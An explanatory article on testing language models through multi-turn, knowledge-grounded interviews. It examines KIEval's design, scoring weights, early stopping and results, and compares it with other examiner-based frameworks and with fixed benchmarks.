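# Testing language models by knowledge-grounded interview instead of fixed question sets

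## Why fixed question sets mislead and what an interview adds

In a knowledge-grounded interview, one language model tests another by questioning it over several turns about a piece of domain knowledge, basing later questions on earlier answers. A judge model, sometimes the same one that asks the questions, scores the conversation. The best-known version is *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024). *KIEval* calls the method "knowledge-grounded" because each conversation starts from a question in an existing test that requires domain knowledge, and "interactive" because of the follow-up questions.

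Researchers proposed the knowledge-grounded interview to address faults in benchmarks, the fixed question sets ordinarily used to test language models. In a benchmark, every model gets the same questions, written in advance, and its score is usually the percentage it answers correctly.

### How a fixed question set produces a score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because its makers took more care than most. They wanted a harder test because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions. The organisers tried each question on several leading models and kept only those the models failed, which left about 13,000 questions after some 70,000 attempts. The organisers and reviewers with graduate degrees then picked 2,500 of these.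 About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. A model compares each final answer with the answer key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal.

In January 2025 the best model on the full exam, OpenAI's o1, scored 8%. In September, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) said all reported scores were below 30%. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

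The two scores are not quite comparable. Phan and colleagues describe no tools in their setup, and the 8% was low partly because they had removed the questions that models of the day could answer. Even allowing generously for both, the score rose steeply in 22 months for a test meant to be the last of its kind. The exam does still separate models, as Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, 17 points behind.

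### Saturation, contamination and short answers

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to each other, and to the highest score anyone reaches, that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the gap one would expect from luck in the choice of questions. The resulting ratio, R, is used to calculate an index, S = exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.7 or more counted as high saturation. If the top model scores 92% and the fifth 88%, the index is 0.84 on a set of 400 questions but 0.41 on a set of 10,000, because a larger set leaves less room for luck. By this measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks were highly saturated.

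That figure is less reliable than it looks. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the textbook formula with its square root, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. This increases the estimated noise, which raises the index. When they used the textbook formula, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

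Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Using free-text answers instead of multiple choice also made no difference, and those groups were of decent size, at 31 and 28 benchmarks. Testers should therefore not expect interviews to cure saturation just because they let the model write more. Saturation is also not always a fault, since the models may have mastered the subject.

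Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, and most benchmarks are on the internet. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) checked for it directly by blanking out parts of questions from two public benchmarks, AGIEval and C-Eval, and giving models three attempts to fill each gap. The models restored substantially more of the public questions than of the paper's own private ones, which suggests that they had seen the public text before. The two models that C-Eval over-ranked most, by two places each, also had the highest completion rates. Two models are weak evidence that contamination raised the rankings, and rankings from two tests with different content would differ somewhat even without it.

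The third weakness is that a short answer shows little of the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess or a faulty derivation earns the same point as real understanding. Researchers often turn open questions into multiple choice anyway because, as *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023) explains, an open question has too many good answers for software to grade by matching text. *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 reached the right answer through an error on 3% of a set of competition mathematics problems. That is a sizable share of its correct answers, since it solved only about 16% of the problems under ordinary grading.

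Short answers may also hide differences between models. On MMLU, Meta's Llama 2 70B beat GPT-3.5, 61.8% to 58.2%. When Yu and colleagues interviewed both models starting from MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 led, 96.2 to 89.6. They conclude that traditional benchmarks may understate the gaps between models. But their interview score also rewards coherence and conciseness, so GPT-3.5's lead may reflect better conversation rather than more knowledge.

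### Four ways to put a question

An interview has three roles. The candidate is the model under test. The examiner, which Yu and colleagues call the "interactor" and Kim and colleagues call the "interviewer", writes and asks the questions. The judge scores the answers. In some frameworks, one model is both examiner and judge. A fixed question set needs no examiner during the test, and often no judge.

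Two designs fall between the plain answer key and the full interview, and people easily confuse them with interviews. The table shows one question, adapted from Bai and colleagues, under all four designs.

| Design | What happens | What a different candidate gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with an answer key | "Which material do manufacturers mainly use for semiconductor devices?" The key says silicon, and software looks for a match. | The same question |
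| Fixed questions with a judge | The same question, with "Explain your answer" added. A judge model reads the explanation and gives it, say, 3 out of 4. | The same question |
| New questions, fixed before the test | The week before the test, a model writes a fresh variant: "Which element are most chip wafers made of?" | The same variant |
| Questions that depend on the answers | The candidate says "silicon". The examiner asks what advantages silicon has. | Perhaps another question: a candidate that said "copper" might have to explain how copper could act as a switch |

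Only the last design is interactive in the sense that matters for knowledge-grounded interviews. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) use the same criterion in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*: what the candidate meets next must depend at least partly on what it did before, and that dependence must matter for the evaluation. Having several turns is not enough to meet this criterion. MT-Bench, a well-known set of 80 two-turn tasks with a judge, asks the same second question whatever the candidate said first. Kim and colleagues point out that some of these second questions refer back to the first answer, for instance to its fifth example, and make no sense if the candidate gave fewer than five.

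Freshly written questions are not enough either, because a test made of them can still be static. *TRACE BENCH* (2026), Kuaishou GameMind Lab's framework for testing how well models play a role, counts a test as static if its targets are mostly fixed once it begins, whether or not a person wrote the items by hand.

Bai and colleagues put the silicon question to Flan-T5, a model from Google, which answered correctly. Asked a follow-up about silicon's advantages, Flan-T5 replied that silicon is a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element on Earth. The second claim is false, and the reply barely addresses the question. A test scored only against an answer key would have given the model full credit for its first answer and missed this weakness. Still, anyone who expected the answer "silicon" could have written this follow-up in advance. An examiner adds more than a script when it follows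 up on something unexpected in the answer, such as the odd remark about nonrenewable resources.

Using a judge makes it possible to grade long answers, and fresh questions make memorised answers less useful. Basing questions on the candidate's earlier answers also lets the interviewer probe weak points in them, but two candidates then no longer sit the same test. Xuan and colleagues credit fixed question sets with comparability and repeatability, and want interaction added only where it is part of the ability being tested. Knowing about silicon doesn't obviously involve interaction. The case for knowledge interviews therefore depends on the claim that a few well-chosen follow-ups separate understanding from recall better than the same number of fresh questions would.

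Scores can saturate in all of these designs. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 new questions, ChatGPT earned full marks on 99.3% of them at the first attempt. GPT-3.5 scored 97.6 out of 100 in the KIEval sessions that started from an easy science benchmark. An examiner has to ask harder questions as candidates improve, and a conversational format does not ensure this.

### From examiner to interviewer

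This line of work began in June 2023 with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner, by Bai and colleagues, in which one model wrote the questions, asked follow-ups and graded the answers. The model being tested, or candidate, saw each follow-up without the earlier exchange, because most models of the time could not hold a conversation over several turns. TreeEval and KIEval followed in February 2024. In KIEval, Yu and colleagues present their interactor as the first of its kind. That is fair if it means a separate examiner in a continuous dialogue, but Language-Model-as-an-Examiner had used follow-up questions eight months earlier. Auto-Arena, from May 2024, has candidates question each other. LLM-as-an-Interviewer, by Kim and colleagues, came in December 2024 and added feedback, with the examiner pointing out an error and letting the candidate try again. JudgeAgent appeared in September 2025 and Interactive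 Benchmarks in March 2026.

### Reading the numbers

Papers on interviews lean on a handful of statistics to show that their scores deserve trust.

Correlation measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. If a judge model and a person both score the same hundred answers, the Pearson correlation is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's version applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. C-Eval and *LLMEval-Fair*, for example, put 26.7% of model pairs in opposite orders, which without ties would make tau about 0.47.

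Two raters' scores can be highly correlated without being the same. A judge that always gave one point more than a person would have a perfect correlation with that person. Cohen's kappa is stricter because it measures how often two raters choose the same category, corrected for chance. If they agree on a share p of the answers and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). For example, two raters who each pass 70% of answers would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so if they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only 0.52. The three human experts who checked KIEval's scores had an average kappa of 0.62 with one another. Yu and colleagues call this substantial, but it also means that the experts' scores are an imperfect standard.

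The standard deviation across runs measures how much a score varies between repeats of the whole test. Three runs that give 71, 74 and 77 have a standard deviation of 3. A second model with a true average of 76 and the same spread would still score lower than the first in about a third of single-run comparisons.

A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same score, and valid if the score measures what its makers claim. A model that has memorised the answer key gets the same high mark every time, so its score is reliable but nearly worthless as a measure of knowledge. Interviews aim for better validity but may be less reliable, because the examiner improvises. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by switching off random sampling and fixing the seed, so that a repeated session should give the same result. A harder test of reliability is whether the candidate would get the same score from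 a different examiner or with a different sample of starting questions.

KIEval's headline figure, a Pearson correlation of 0.81 between its scores and human ratings, is evidence for only part of its validity. People and the judge model scored the same answers to the same questions, one round at a time, and largely agreed about which were better. The correlation therefore doesn't measure whether the examiner asked the right questions.

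## How a KIEval session runs and is scored

A KIEval session starts from one benchmark question, called the seed question, and lasts up to five rounds of question and answer. The session's score is a weighted average of the judge's ratings of those answers.

Yu and colleagues tested seven candidates this way: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Yi 6B and MPT 7B. They took 200 seed questions from each of five multiple-choice benchmarks, so each candidate went through 1,000 sessions. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain science questions, MMLU covers 57 subjects in English, and C-Eval covers 52 in Chinese. HellaSwag questions are about how an everyday scene continues, so they test common sense more than domain knowledge and are an odd starting point for a knowledge interview. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo was both examiner and judge. All these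 models are now about three years old, so their scores matter mainly as evidence of how the method behaves.

### Choosing the seed questions

The program uses the fixed random seed to draw a sample of benchmark questions. It keeps only those that both the examiner and judge models answer correctly, because a judge that can't answer a question probably can't grade a discussion of it.

This filter doesn't guarantee that the judge knows the answer to the seed question. Because GPT-4 Turbo played both roles, only one model had to get each question right, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If GPT-4 Turbo had known 80% of the answers and guessed the rest, about one in 17 of the questions kept would have passed on a lucky guess. The filter also covers only the seed question, and no step checks whether the judge knows the answers to the follow-ups, which go beyond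 it.

The filter also makes interview scores harder to compare with benchmark scores. Yu and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy on the full question sets, from about 1,170 questions for ARC-Challenge to about 14,000 for MMLU, and gave the candidate five solved examples before each question. The interviews start from the 200 questions per benchmark that passed the filter, so they leave out the ones that GPT-4 Turbo got wrong. Measuring accuracy on the same 200 questions would have made the comparison cleaner.

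### How the conversation goes

The candidate first answers the seed question, as it would in an ordinary benchmark. The examiner gets the question, the correct answer and the candidate's answer, and writes the opening question of the dialogue. The candidate replies and the judge rates the reply. Unless the judge stops the session, the examiner reads the dialogue so far and writes the next question. This repeats until the fifth round.

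The judge rates only the replies in the dialogue, so the answer to the seed question doesn't count towards the score. A candidate that picks the wrong option can still get full marks if it then reasons well. For each rating, the judge receives the dialogue so far and its own earlier ratings. The published algorithm doesn't list the answer key among the judge's inputs.

The two roles are separate even when one model fills both, so researchers can give a finished conversation to a second judge, as Yu and colleagues did with Claude 3 Opus.

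Each model has its own prompt. In the candidate's short prompt, Yu and colleagues ask it to act as a helpful assistant and give concise, accurate answers of under 200 words. The examiner's prompt is longer and shapes the interview much more. It describes an expert interviewer who brings out the reasoning behind an answer and challenges the assumptions in it. The examiner must stay neutral, and it must not teach, endorse anything false, or comment on the answers, since commenting is the judge's job. It should also skip greetings and avoid asking too much at once.

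Some of these instructions partly conflict. The examiner should ask the candidate to describe its rationale, but avoid having it merely explain its choice. It should also "uncover and address any misconceptions" without educating the candidate. A good human interviewer could find a compromise, and GPT-4 Turbo presumably did too, but another examiner model might find a different one. The prompt also describes the candidate's answer as probably wrong, which may distort the examiner's questions when the answer is right.

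The prompt contains no instruction to make the questions harder from round to round. A session's depth depends largely on how the examiner model responds to the request to challenge assumptions.

### An invented session

The following session is invented. The seed question asks what causes Earth's seasons, and the candidate correctly picks the tilt of Earth's axis.

The examiner first asks what would happen to the seasons if Earth's axis had no tilt. The candidate says they would almost disappear. In round 2, the examiner asks whether Earth's changing distance from the Sun could explain the seasons instead. The candidate says no, because the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons at the same time. Both answers are correct and well argued.

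In round 3 the examiner asks how the tilt makes summers warmer. The candidate mentions longer days but leaves out the steeper angle of the sunlight. In round 4 the examiner asks why the North Pole stays cold in June, when the Sun never sets there. The candidate correctly says that ice reflects sunlight, but adds that the pole is much farther from the Sun than the equator is. The examiner doesn't correct this, but asks in round 5 how it fits with what the candidate said earlier about distance. The candidate replies that the pole is millions of kilometres farther away, which is enough to keep it cold, though the real difference is a few thousand kilometres.

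A judge might rate the five answers like this:

| Round | Accuracy | Logic | Relevance | Coherence | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

### What the judge rates

Accuracy means factual correctness, and logic means sound reasoning that supports the conclusion. A relevant answer stays on the topic and within the role of an assistant. A coherent answer fits the rest of the conversation, including what the candidate said earlier, which is why the last answer in the invented session gets a 1. Conciseness covers brevity and clarity.

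Ratings are whole numbers from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong). The scale has no midpoint, so the judge must rate each answer above or below average. The judge writes a short comment before each rating, and its prompt includes an instruction not to let a low rating for one aspect affect another.

The judge barely separated accuracy from logic, so for most purposes KIEval has four aspects rather than five. Across all 35 combinations of candidate and benchmark, the two scores never differ by more than 3.3 points on a scale that runs up to 100. Some agreement is expected because wrong facts and bad reasoning often go together. But an interview should be a good way to catch true statements backed by faulty arguments, and if those had been frequent, the two scores would have differed more.

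The judge also gives an overall rating in every round, and the overall KIEval score seems to come from this rating, not from an average of the five aspect scores. For example, MPT 7B's aspect scores average 67.7 across the benchmarks, but its overall score is 62.2, closer to its scores for accuracy (56.8) and logic (57.9). The judge evidently gives more weight to facts and reasoning than to style, which is sensible for a test of knowledge. But its prompt doesn't specify how much more, so another judge model might weight them differently.

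### When the judge ends a session

The judge's prompt lets it stop a session after any answer that is off topic, is empty, breaks a rule, repeats itself, or abandons the candidate's role (for instance, by starting to interview the examiner). The main text of Yu and colleagues' paper gives a slightly different list, which includes "hallucinatory content", meaning things the candidate made up.

That difference could change what an interview reveals. In the invented session, the candidate's claim about the distance to the pole is false but on topic, so under the list in the prompt, the session continues and the examiner can follow up on the claim. If made-up content were a reason to stop, the judge could end the session in round 4, before the examiner asked the most revealing question. The list in the prompt is better for probing knowledge, and it is the one the judge received.

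Most sessions ran close to full length. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.88 rounds, and MPT 7B, the weakest candidate, averaged 4.15. Sessions were shorter on C-Eval, the Chinese benchmark, where every candidate except GPT-3.5 averaged fewer than four rounds.

### From ratings to a score

For a session of n rounds with scores s₁ to sₙ, the KIEval score is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = exp(−i/n).

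The weights fall from round to round. With five rounds, they are 0.82, 0.67, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.37, or 29%, 23%, 19%, 16% and 13% of the total weight. The first round counts 2.2 times as much as the last, and the first two rounds make up just over half of the total.

A perfect session scores 1.0, or 100 in the results tables. Yu and colleagues don't explain how they convert ratings of 1 to 4 into a score out of 1. A natural way is to subtract 1 and divide by 3, so that a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 4 becomes 1. The overall ratings in the invented session, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, then become 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.70. The same ratings in reverse order give 0.49, although the unweighted average is 0.60 in both cases.

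Dividing each rating by 4 would be just as natural and would give 0.78 and 0.62 instead. The lowest possible score would then be 0.25, and every gap between candidates would shrink by a quarter. This makes the published scores hard to interpret on their own. If no rounds are missing, MPT 7B's 44.9 on C-Eval corresponds to an average rating of about 1.8 if ratings are divided by 4, and about 2.3 under the other conversion.

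Early stopping adds a bigger uncertainty, because the score has to treat the missing rounds somehow. Suppose a candidate gets 4, 4 and 1, and the judge stops the session there. With the subtract-and-divide conversion, the score depends heavily on the rule:

| Treatment of the two missing rounds | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 0.52 |
| Leave them out and keep the five-round weights | 0.73 |
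| Leave them out and recompute the weights for three rounds | 0.77 |

A candidate that continued after the same start with two weak answers, each rated 2, would score 0.62. So if the program leaves out missing rounds, a candidate can score higher by doing so badly that the judge stops the session. Counting missing rounds as zero avoids this and fits the stated aim of measuring how well candidates keep up a meaningful conversation. The published code must determine how ratings become scores and how missing rounds count, but the instructions Yu and colleagues provide with it explain neither. Anyone comparing new results with theirs should check the code first.

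### What the interviews found

The table gives averages over the five benchmarks. The two aspect columns and the number of rounds are averages of the figures Yu and colleagues report for each benchmark.

| Candidate | Benchmark accuracy | KIEval, overall | KIEval, accuracy aspect | KIEval, conciseness aspect | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.1 | 92.1 | 90.5 | 95.5 | 4.88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.2 | 81.1 | 79.1 | 74.8 | 4.53 |
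| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 79.6 | 4.48 |
| Yi 6B | 75.4 | 74.3 | 72.2 | 70.5 | 4.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4 | 72.4 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 4.34 |
| MPT 7B | 36.8 | 62.2 | 56.8 | 76.9 | 4.15 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B have nearly the same benchmark accuracy, but GPT-3.5 scores 11 points higher in the interviews. Part of that lead may come from better writing, since GPT-3.5 scores over 20 points higher on conciseness. But it also leads by 11 points on the interviews' accuracy score alone, so style can't be the whole explanation unless the judge also gives well-written answers higher marks for accuracy.

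Much of this lead comes from C-Eval, a set of questions in Chinese on which GPT-3.5 is 22 points ahead. On the four English benchmarks, the interview lead falls to about 8 points, while the two models' benchmark accuracies are almost identical (77.5 and 77.2). So the result holds without C-Eval, though it is less striking.

This doesn't show that interviews separate models better in general. Across all seven candidates, benchmark accuracy spans 39 points and the KIEval score spans 30. Llama 2 70B beats Llama 2 7B by 21 points on accuracy and by 9 in the interviews. But KIEval points and percentage points of accuracy are different units, so these gaps don't show that benchmarks separate models better either. Comparing the two methods would require dividing each gap by its standard error, and Yu and colleagues give no standard errors for the interview scores.

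Two other tests that use a judge model rank the top two models in opposite orders. MT-Bench, like KIEval, scores GPT-3.5 higher than Llama 2 70B, 8.39 to 6.86. AlpacaEval, which reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, scores Llama 2 70B higher, 92.7 to 81.7.

The interviews and the benchmarks rank most candidates similarly. Across the seven candidates, the correlation between KIEval score and accuracy is 0.81 to 0.89 on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but drops to 0.69 on HellaSwag and 0.43 on C-Eval. The main outlier is Yi 6B, which has the highest average accuracy but comes fourth in the interviews. Yu and colleagues suspect contamination. Without Yi 6B, the correlation is at least 0.86 on every benchmark. Dropping the model that fits worst will usually raise a correlation, so this isn't independent evidence against Yi 6B. It does suggest that for the other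 six candidates, a long and fairly expensive interview mostly reproduced the ranking from a multiple-choice test.

### Whether early rounds should count most

The opening round has the largest weight. A candidate that starts well and ends in nonsense, like the one in the invented session, scores 0.70, compared with 0.49 for one that starts badly and finishes well. This weighting seems backwards for a test of depth. The later rounds are probably the best test of whether a candidate understands the subject, because the opening question stays closest to the seed question, which the candidate may have seen in training.

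There are still decent arguments for the weighting. Sessions diverge as the examiner reacts to different answers, so the early rounds are the most comparable between candidates. Later answers may also benefit from hints in the examiner's questions. Yu and colleagues justify the weighting differently, saying that their score emphasises "sustained and high-quality conversations". But the weighting doesn't emphasise sustained quality, since a collapse in the last round lowers the score less than half as much as the same collapse in the first.

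Their evidence for the weights is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They took the conversations from their study of agreement with human raters, scored them with and without the falling weights and early stopping, and correlated each version with the human ratings:

| Falling weights | Early stopping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
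| Yes | Yes | 0.768 | 0.759 | 0.625 |
| No | Yes | 0.730 | 0.721 | 0.588 |
| Yes | No | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.623 |
| No | No | 0.691 | 0.715 | 0.588 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the weights and early stopping both help. The evidence for the weights is stronger because they improve all three correlations. Early stopping raises the Pearson correlation by 0.03 to 0.04 but hardly changes Kendall's tau, so it does little to improve the ranking of the conversations.

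The sample was only 100 conversations, which gives the 0.768 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.84. All four versions use the same conversations, so the differences between them are estimated more precisely than this interval suggests, but the paper includes no test of whether those differences could be due to chance.

It is also unclear which rounds the human ratings in the ablation covered. In the main comparison, human raters rated a single round from each conversation. If the ablation used those ratings, and the rounds were mostly early ones, a score that favours early rounds would match them better for that reason alone.

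Even a solid improvement in agreement wouldn't show that the weights help to measure depth. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for everyday conversation, cites Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) for the finding that early turns have an outsized effect on how people perceive an interaction. If KIEval's raters judged whole conversations and had the same tendency, the falling weights could improve agreement by imitating it. That is useful for predicting how much people will like a conversation, but less useful for finding where a candidate's knowledge ends.

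The first answer may count for even more than its 29% weight. The judge is prompted to base each overall rating on the whole interaction so far, so a poor opening can also lower the overall ratings of later rounds. If each overall rating were the average quality of all the answers up to that point, the first answer would determine 53% of the final score and the fifth less than 3%. The real effect is probably smaller, since the judge also has to rate the latest answer, but like the weights, it gives early answers more influence.

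*Enjoy Your Talk* deals with the weighting problem by reporting two scores for every conversation, one with extra weight on early turns and one without. It also recomputes the weights for the actual length when a conversation ends early. This works because its conversations end early only when the simulated user has reached its goal. In KIEval, an early end means that the candidate failed, so the same rule would produce the inflated 0.77 from the earlier example.

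KIEval could also report both scores without repeating the interviews, since the ratings already exist. A third score that gives the last rounds the most weight would more directly test the method's main idea, that follow-up questions expose shallow knowledge. If they do, candidates that have only memorised the benchmark should fall further behind on this score than on the published one.

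## Where the examiner's questions get their knowledge

To grade a reply, the judge needs a source for the right answer. Existing frameworks use four: the examiner's own memory, a benchmark question with its answer, a full reference solution, or a collection of texts. Tying questions and scores to a definite source is called grounding. The invented examples below show how the source affects the question.

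| Source | What the examiner receives | A question it might ask | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | The word "astronomy" | Why does Mars have seasons? | The examiner's memory |
| Benchmark question | "What causes Earth's seasons?", with the answer "axial tilt" | What would happen without the tilt? | Mostly the examiner's memory |
| Reference solution | A list of facts about the seasons, and an answer that leaves out the angle of sunlight | Besides longer days, what makes summers warm? | The list |
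| Body of texts | Passages on axial tilt, polar ice and reflected sunlight | Why does Arctic ice survive weeks of constant sunlight? | The passages |

### The examiner's own knowledge

Language-Model-as-an-Examiner needs the least input. Bai and colleagues picked 1,000 domains at random from the categories of Google Trends, a service that tracks popular searches. They gave GPT-4 only the name of each domain, and it wrote ten questions per domain, or 10,000 in all. Three of every ten had to be answerable in 20 words, and the other seven were harder. The questions range from which organisation publishes the World Economic Outlook to how towing capacity affects a truck's performance. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to ask only questions it could confidently answer.

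That last instruction is the main idea of the method, and it came from a pilot study. GPT-4 judged another model's answers to questions from an existing dataset, Natural Questions, and got 18 of 100 judgments wrong. For example, it accepted ShakeAlert as the first earthquake early warning system, but the dataset's answer was Mexico's system from 1991. Bai and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 didn't have enough knowledge about the questions and that an examiner should write its own. Human experts checked GPT-4's answers to 100 questions it had written and found them all correct.

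The contrast between 18 errors and none overstates the benefit. The 18 errors were in judging another model's answers, while the later check covered GPT-4's own answers. A model can answer a question correctly and still misjudge another model's answer to it. At least one of the 18 is also debatable. The candidate was asked when the United States stopped making two-dollar bills and said 1966. GPT-4 marked this wrong because the bills are still in production. The dataset's answer agrees with GPT-4, but the human judge accepted 1966.

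By GPT-4's own classification, 78% of Natural Questions test memory, compared with 22% of the new questions. Another 35% of the new questions ask for analysis, for example of how divorce affects children. Many answers to such a question are defensible, so experts will rarely mark one wrong. Even a perfect result on 100 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, so the full set could still contain up to about 300 wrong answers.

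The bigger problem is that the test leaves out whatever the examiner doesn't know. Suppose a subject consists of 100 facts, and the examiner knows 80 of them. Candidate A knows 70 facts, all among the examiner's 80. Candidate B knows 80, but only 60 of them are among the examiner's. On the examiner's questions, A scores 88% and B scores 75%, although B knows more. Checking the questions wouldn't reveal this, because every question and answer could be correct.

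Bai and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner may be unable to ask detailed questions about areas where its knowledge is limited. When they compared questions from four models on the same 20 domains, each model tended to focus on somewhat different parts of a domain. They propose using several examiners, which widens the coverage but still leaves out anything beyond the knowledge of all of them. An examiner that leaves out anything it may get wrong will probably leave out hard questions too, which may partly explain why ChatGPT got full marks on almost all of the questions.

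### A benchmark question and its answer

KIEval starts from a question that people have already written and answered, so the examiner doesn't have to choose the topic. Any suitable benchmark can supply these seed questions, which makes it easy to cover new subjects and languages.

The interview is less grounded than the name "knowledge-grounded" suggests, though, because the benchmark provides an answer only to the seed question. In the invented session about the seasons, the candidate claims that the North Pole is millions of kilometres farther from the Sun. Nothing in the benchmark question refutes this, so the judge has to supply the correct figure itself.

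The examiner's questions can also contain its own factual errors. A separate judge helps only if it doesn't make the same errors, and GPT-4 Turbo was both examiner and judge in the main experiments. An error about polar climates could shape a question and then lower the score of a candidate whose answer contradicted it. Yu and colleagues warn that a model may not be enough as the only judge for mathematics, coding and fact-checking. This is a serious limitation because fact-checking is a large part of any knowledge interview.

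### A reference solution

LLM-as-an-Interviewer gives the examiner more material, because each seed question comes with a worked solution or a list of facts. The examiner rewrites each question before the interview so that a memorised answer is less useful, and all candidates get the same rewritten questions. Kim and colleagues use one kind of rewrite for MATH, a set of competition problems, and another for DepthQA, a set of science questions that need long answers.

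| Dataset | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | A two-pound cake takes 1.5 cups of flour. How much do two five-pound cakes take? (7.5 cups) | The same, but the two-pound cake takes y cups (5y cups) |
| DepthQA | "What are the properties of straight lines in geometry?" | "What are parallel and perpendicular lines in geometry?" |

In MATH, the examiner replaces a number with an unknown. In DepthQA, it writes a new question that the same reference solution can answer. For example, the solution for straight lines also includes facts about parallel and perpendicular lines, so it covers both the original question and the new one.

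Kim and colleagues wanted the rewritten questions to be about as hard as the originals. The cake problem probably is, for anyone comfortable with algebra, but other problems change more. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is easy to solve by spotting that 2 and 3 work, but if c replaces the 6, the candidate needs the general formula. The prompt also lets the examiner replace a number with "ambiguous words". If the recipe takes "some flour", the candidate has to notice that a number is missing, which is a different skill from solving the problem.

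Rewriting seems to have made MATH harder. Across six candidates, average accuracy fell from 32% on the original questions to 22% on the rewritten ones. Some of that drop could have occurred because models could no longer rely on memorised questions, and some because the marking was stricter, since the interview also requires a sound solution. But Kim and colleagues also trained versions of two small models, OLMoE and Zephyr, without the test questions, and their average accuracy fell too, from 8% to 5% and from 8% to 2%. Memorisation can't easily explain these drops, so the likely causes are harder questions, stricter marking or both. Marking both versions of each question in the same way would separate the effect of difficulty from that of marking.

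The DepthQA score, which is the share of a candidate's stated facts that are right, hardly changed for GPT-4o, fell by 3 to 10 points for four other candidates, and rose by 6 points for Qwen's mathematics model. A change in difficulty makes it misleading to compare interview scores with published benchmark scores, and Kim and colleagues recommend leaving the questions unchanged for that purpose. It is still fair to compare the candidates with one another, since they all get the same rewritten questions.

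Rewriting also introduces errors. Four of the paper's authors checked 105 rewrites by GPT-4o and accepted 89.5% of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got only 73% right.

The reference solution is most useful for the follow-up questions on DepthQA. The framework splits the solution into separate facts and marks which ones the candidate's answer contains. The examiner asks about a missing fact without giving it away. If a candidate explains parallel lines but doesn't say that perpendicular lines meet at 90 degrees, the examiner could ask how to recognise a perpendicular pair. The solution already contains the right answer, so the judge doesn't have to rely on its memory. The checkers accepted 93.8% of GPT-4o's follow-up questions across mathematics and science.

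This approach has two weaknesses. The interview covers only the facts on the list, so it can't show how much more a candidate could answer. And if the examiner keeps the whole solution after rewriting the question, it may count facts as missing that the new question doesn't require. For example, the solution includes the fact that a straight line is the shortest path between two points, but a perfect answer about parallel and perpendicular lines doesn't need to mention it.

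### A body of texts

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws its follow-up questions from a collection of texts, such as medical articles. This lets the examiner move beyond the seed question and still have a written source for each answer.

Their program first turns the collection into a "context graph." It cuts the texts into passages of a few sentences or a paragraph, and a language model lists the entities in each passage, such as diseases, organs or people. Each entity becomes a point in the graph, linked to every other entity in the same passage or document.

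To write a question, the program walks through this graph and collects passages on the way. Shi and colleagues describe a case from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in which the seed question was about a closed abdominal injury (one without an open wound). With some details filled in for illustration, the walk goes like this:

1. GPT-4.1, which serves as the examiner, finds the entities in the seed question. Here they are "closed abdominal injury" and "peritonitis", an inflammation of the abdominal lining.
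2. The program picks one at random, say "peritonitis", finds the most similar entity in the graph, and saves a passage that mentions it.
3. It takes the five linked entities most similar to this one and moves to one of them at random, say "duodenal injury", which is damage to the first part of the small intestine.
4. Among the passages about duodenal injury, it finds the five most relevant to the seed question and saves one of them at random.
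5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of hops. GPT-4.1 then uses the saved passages to write a new question with a short answer, at a difficulty that depends on the candidate's results so far.

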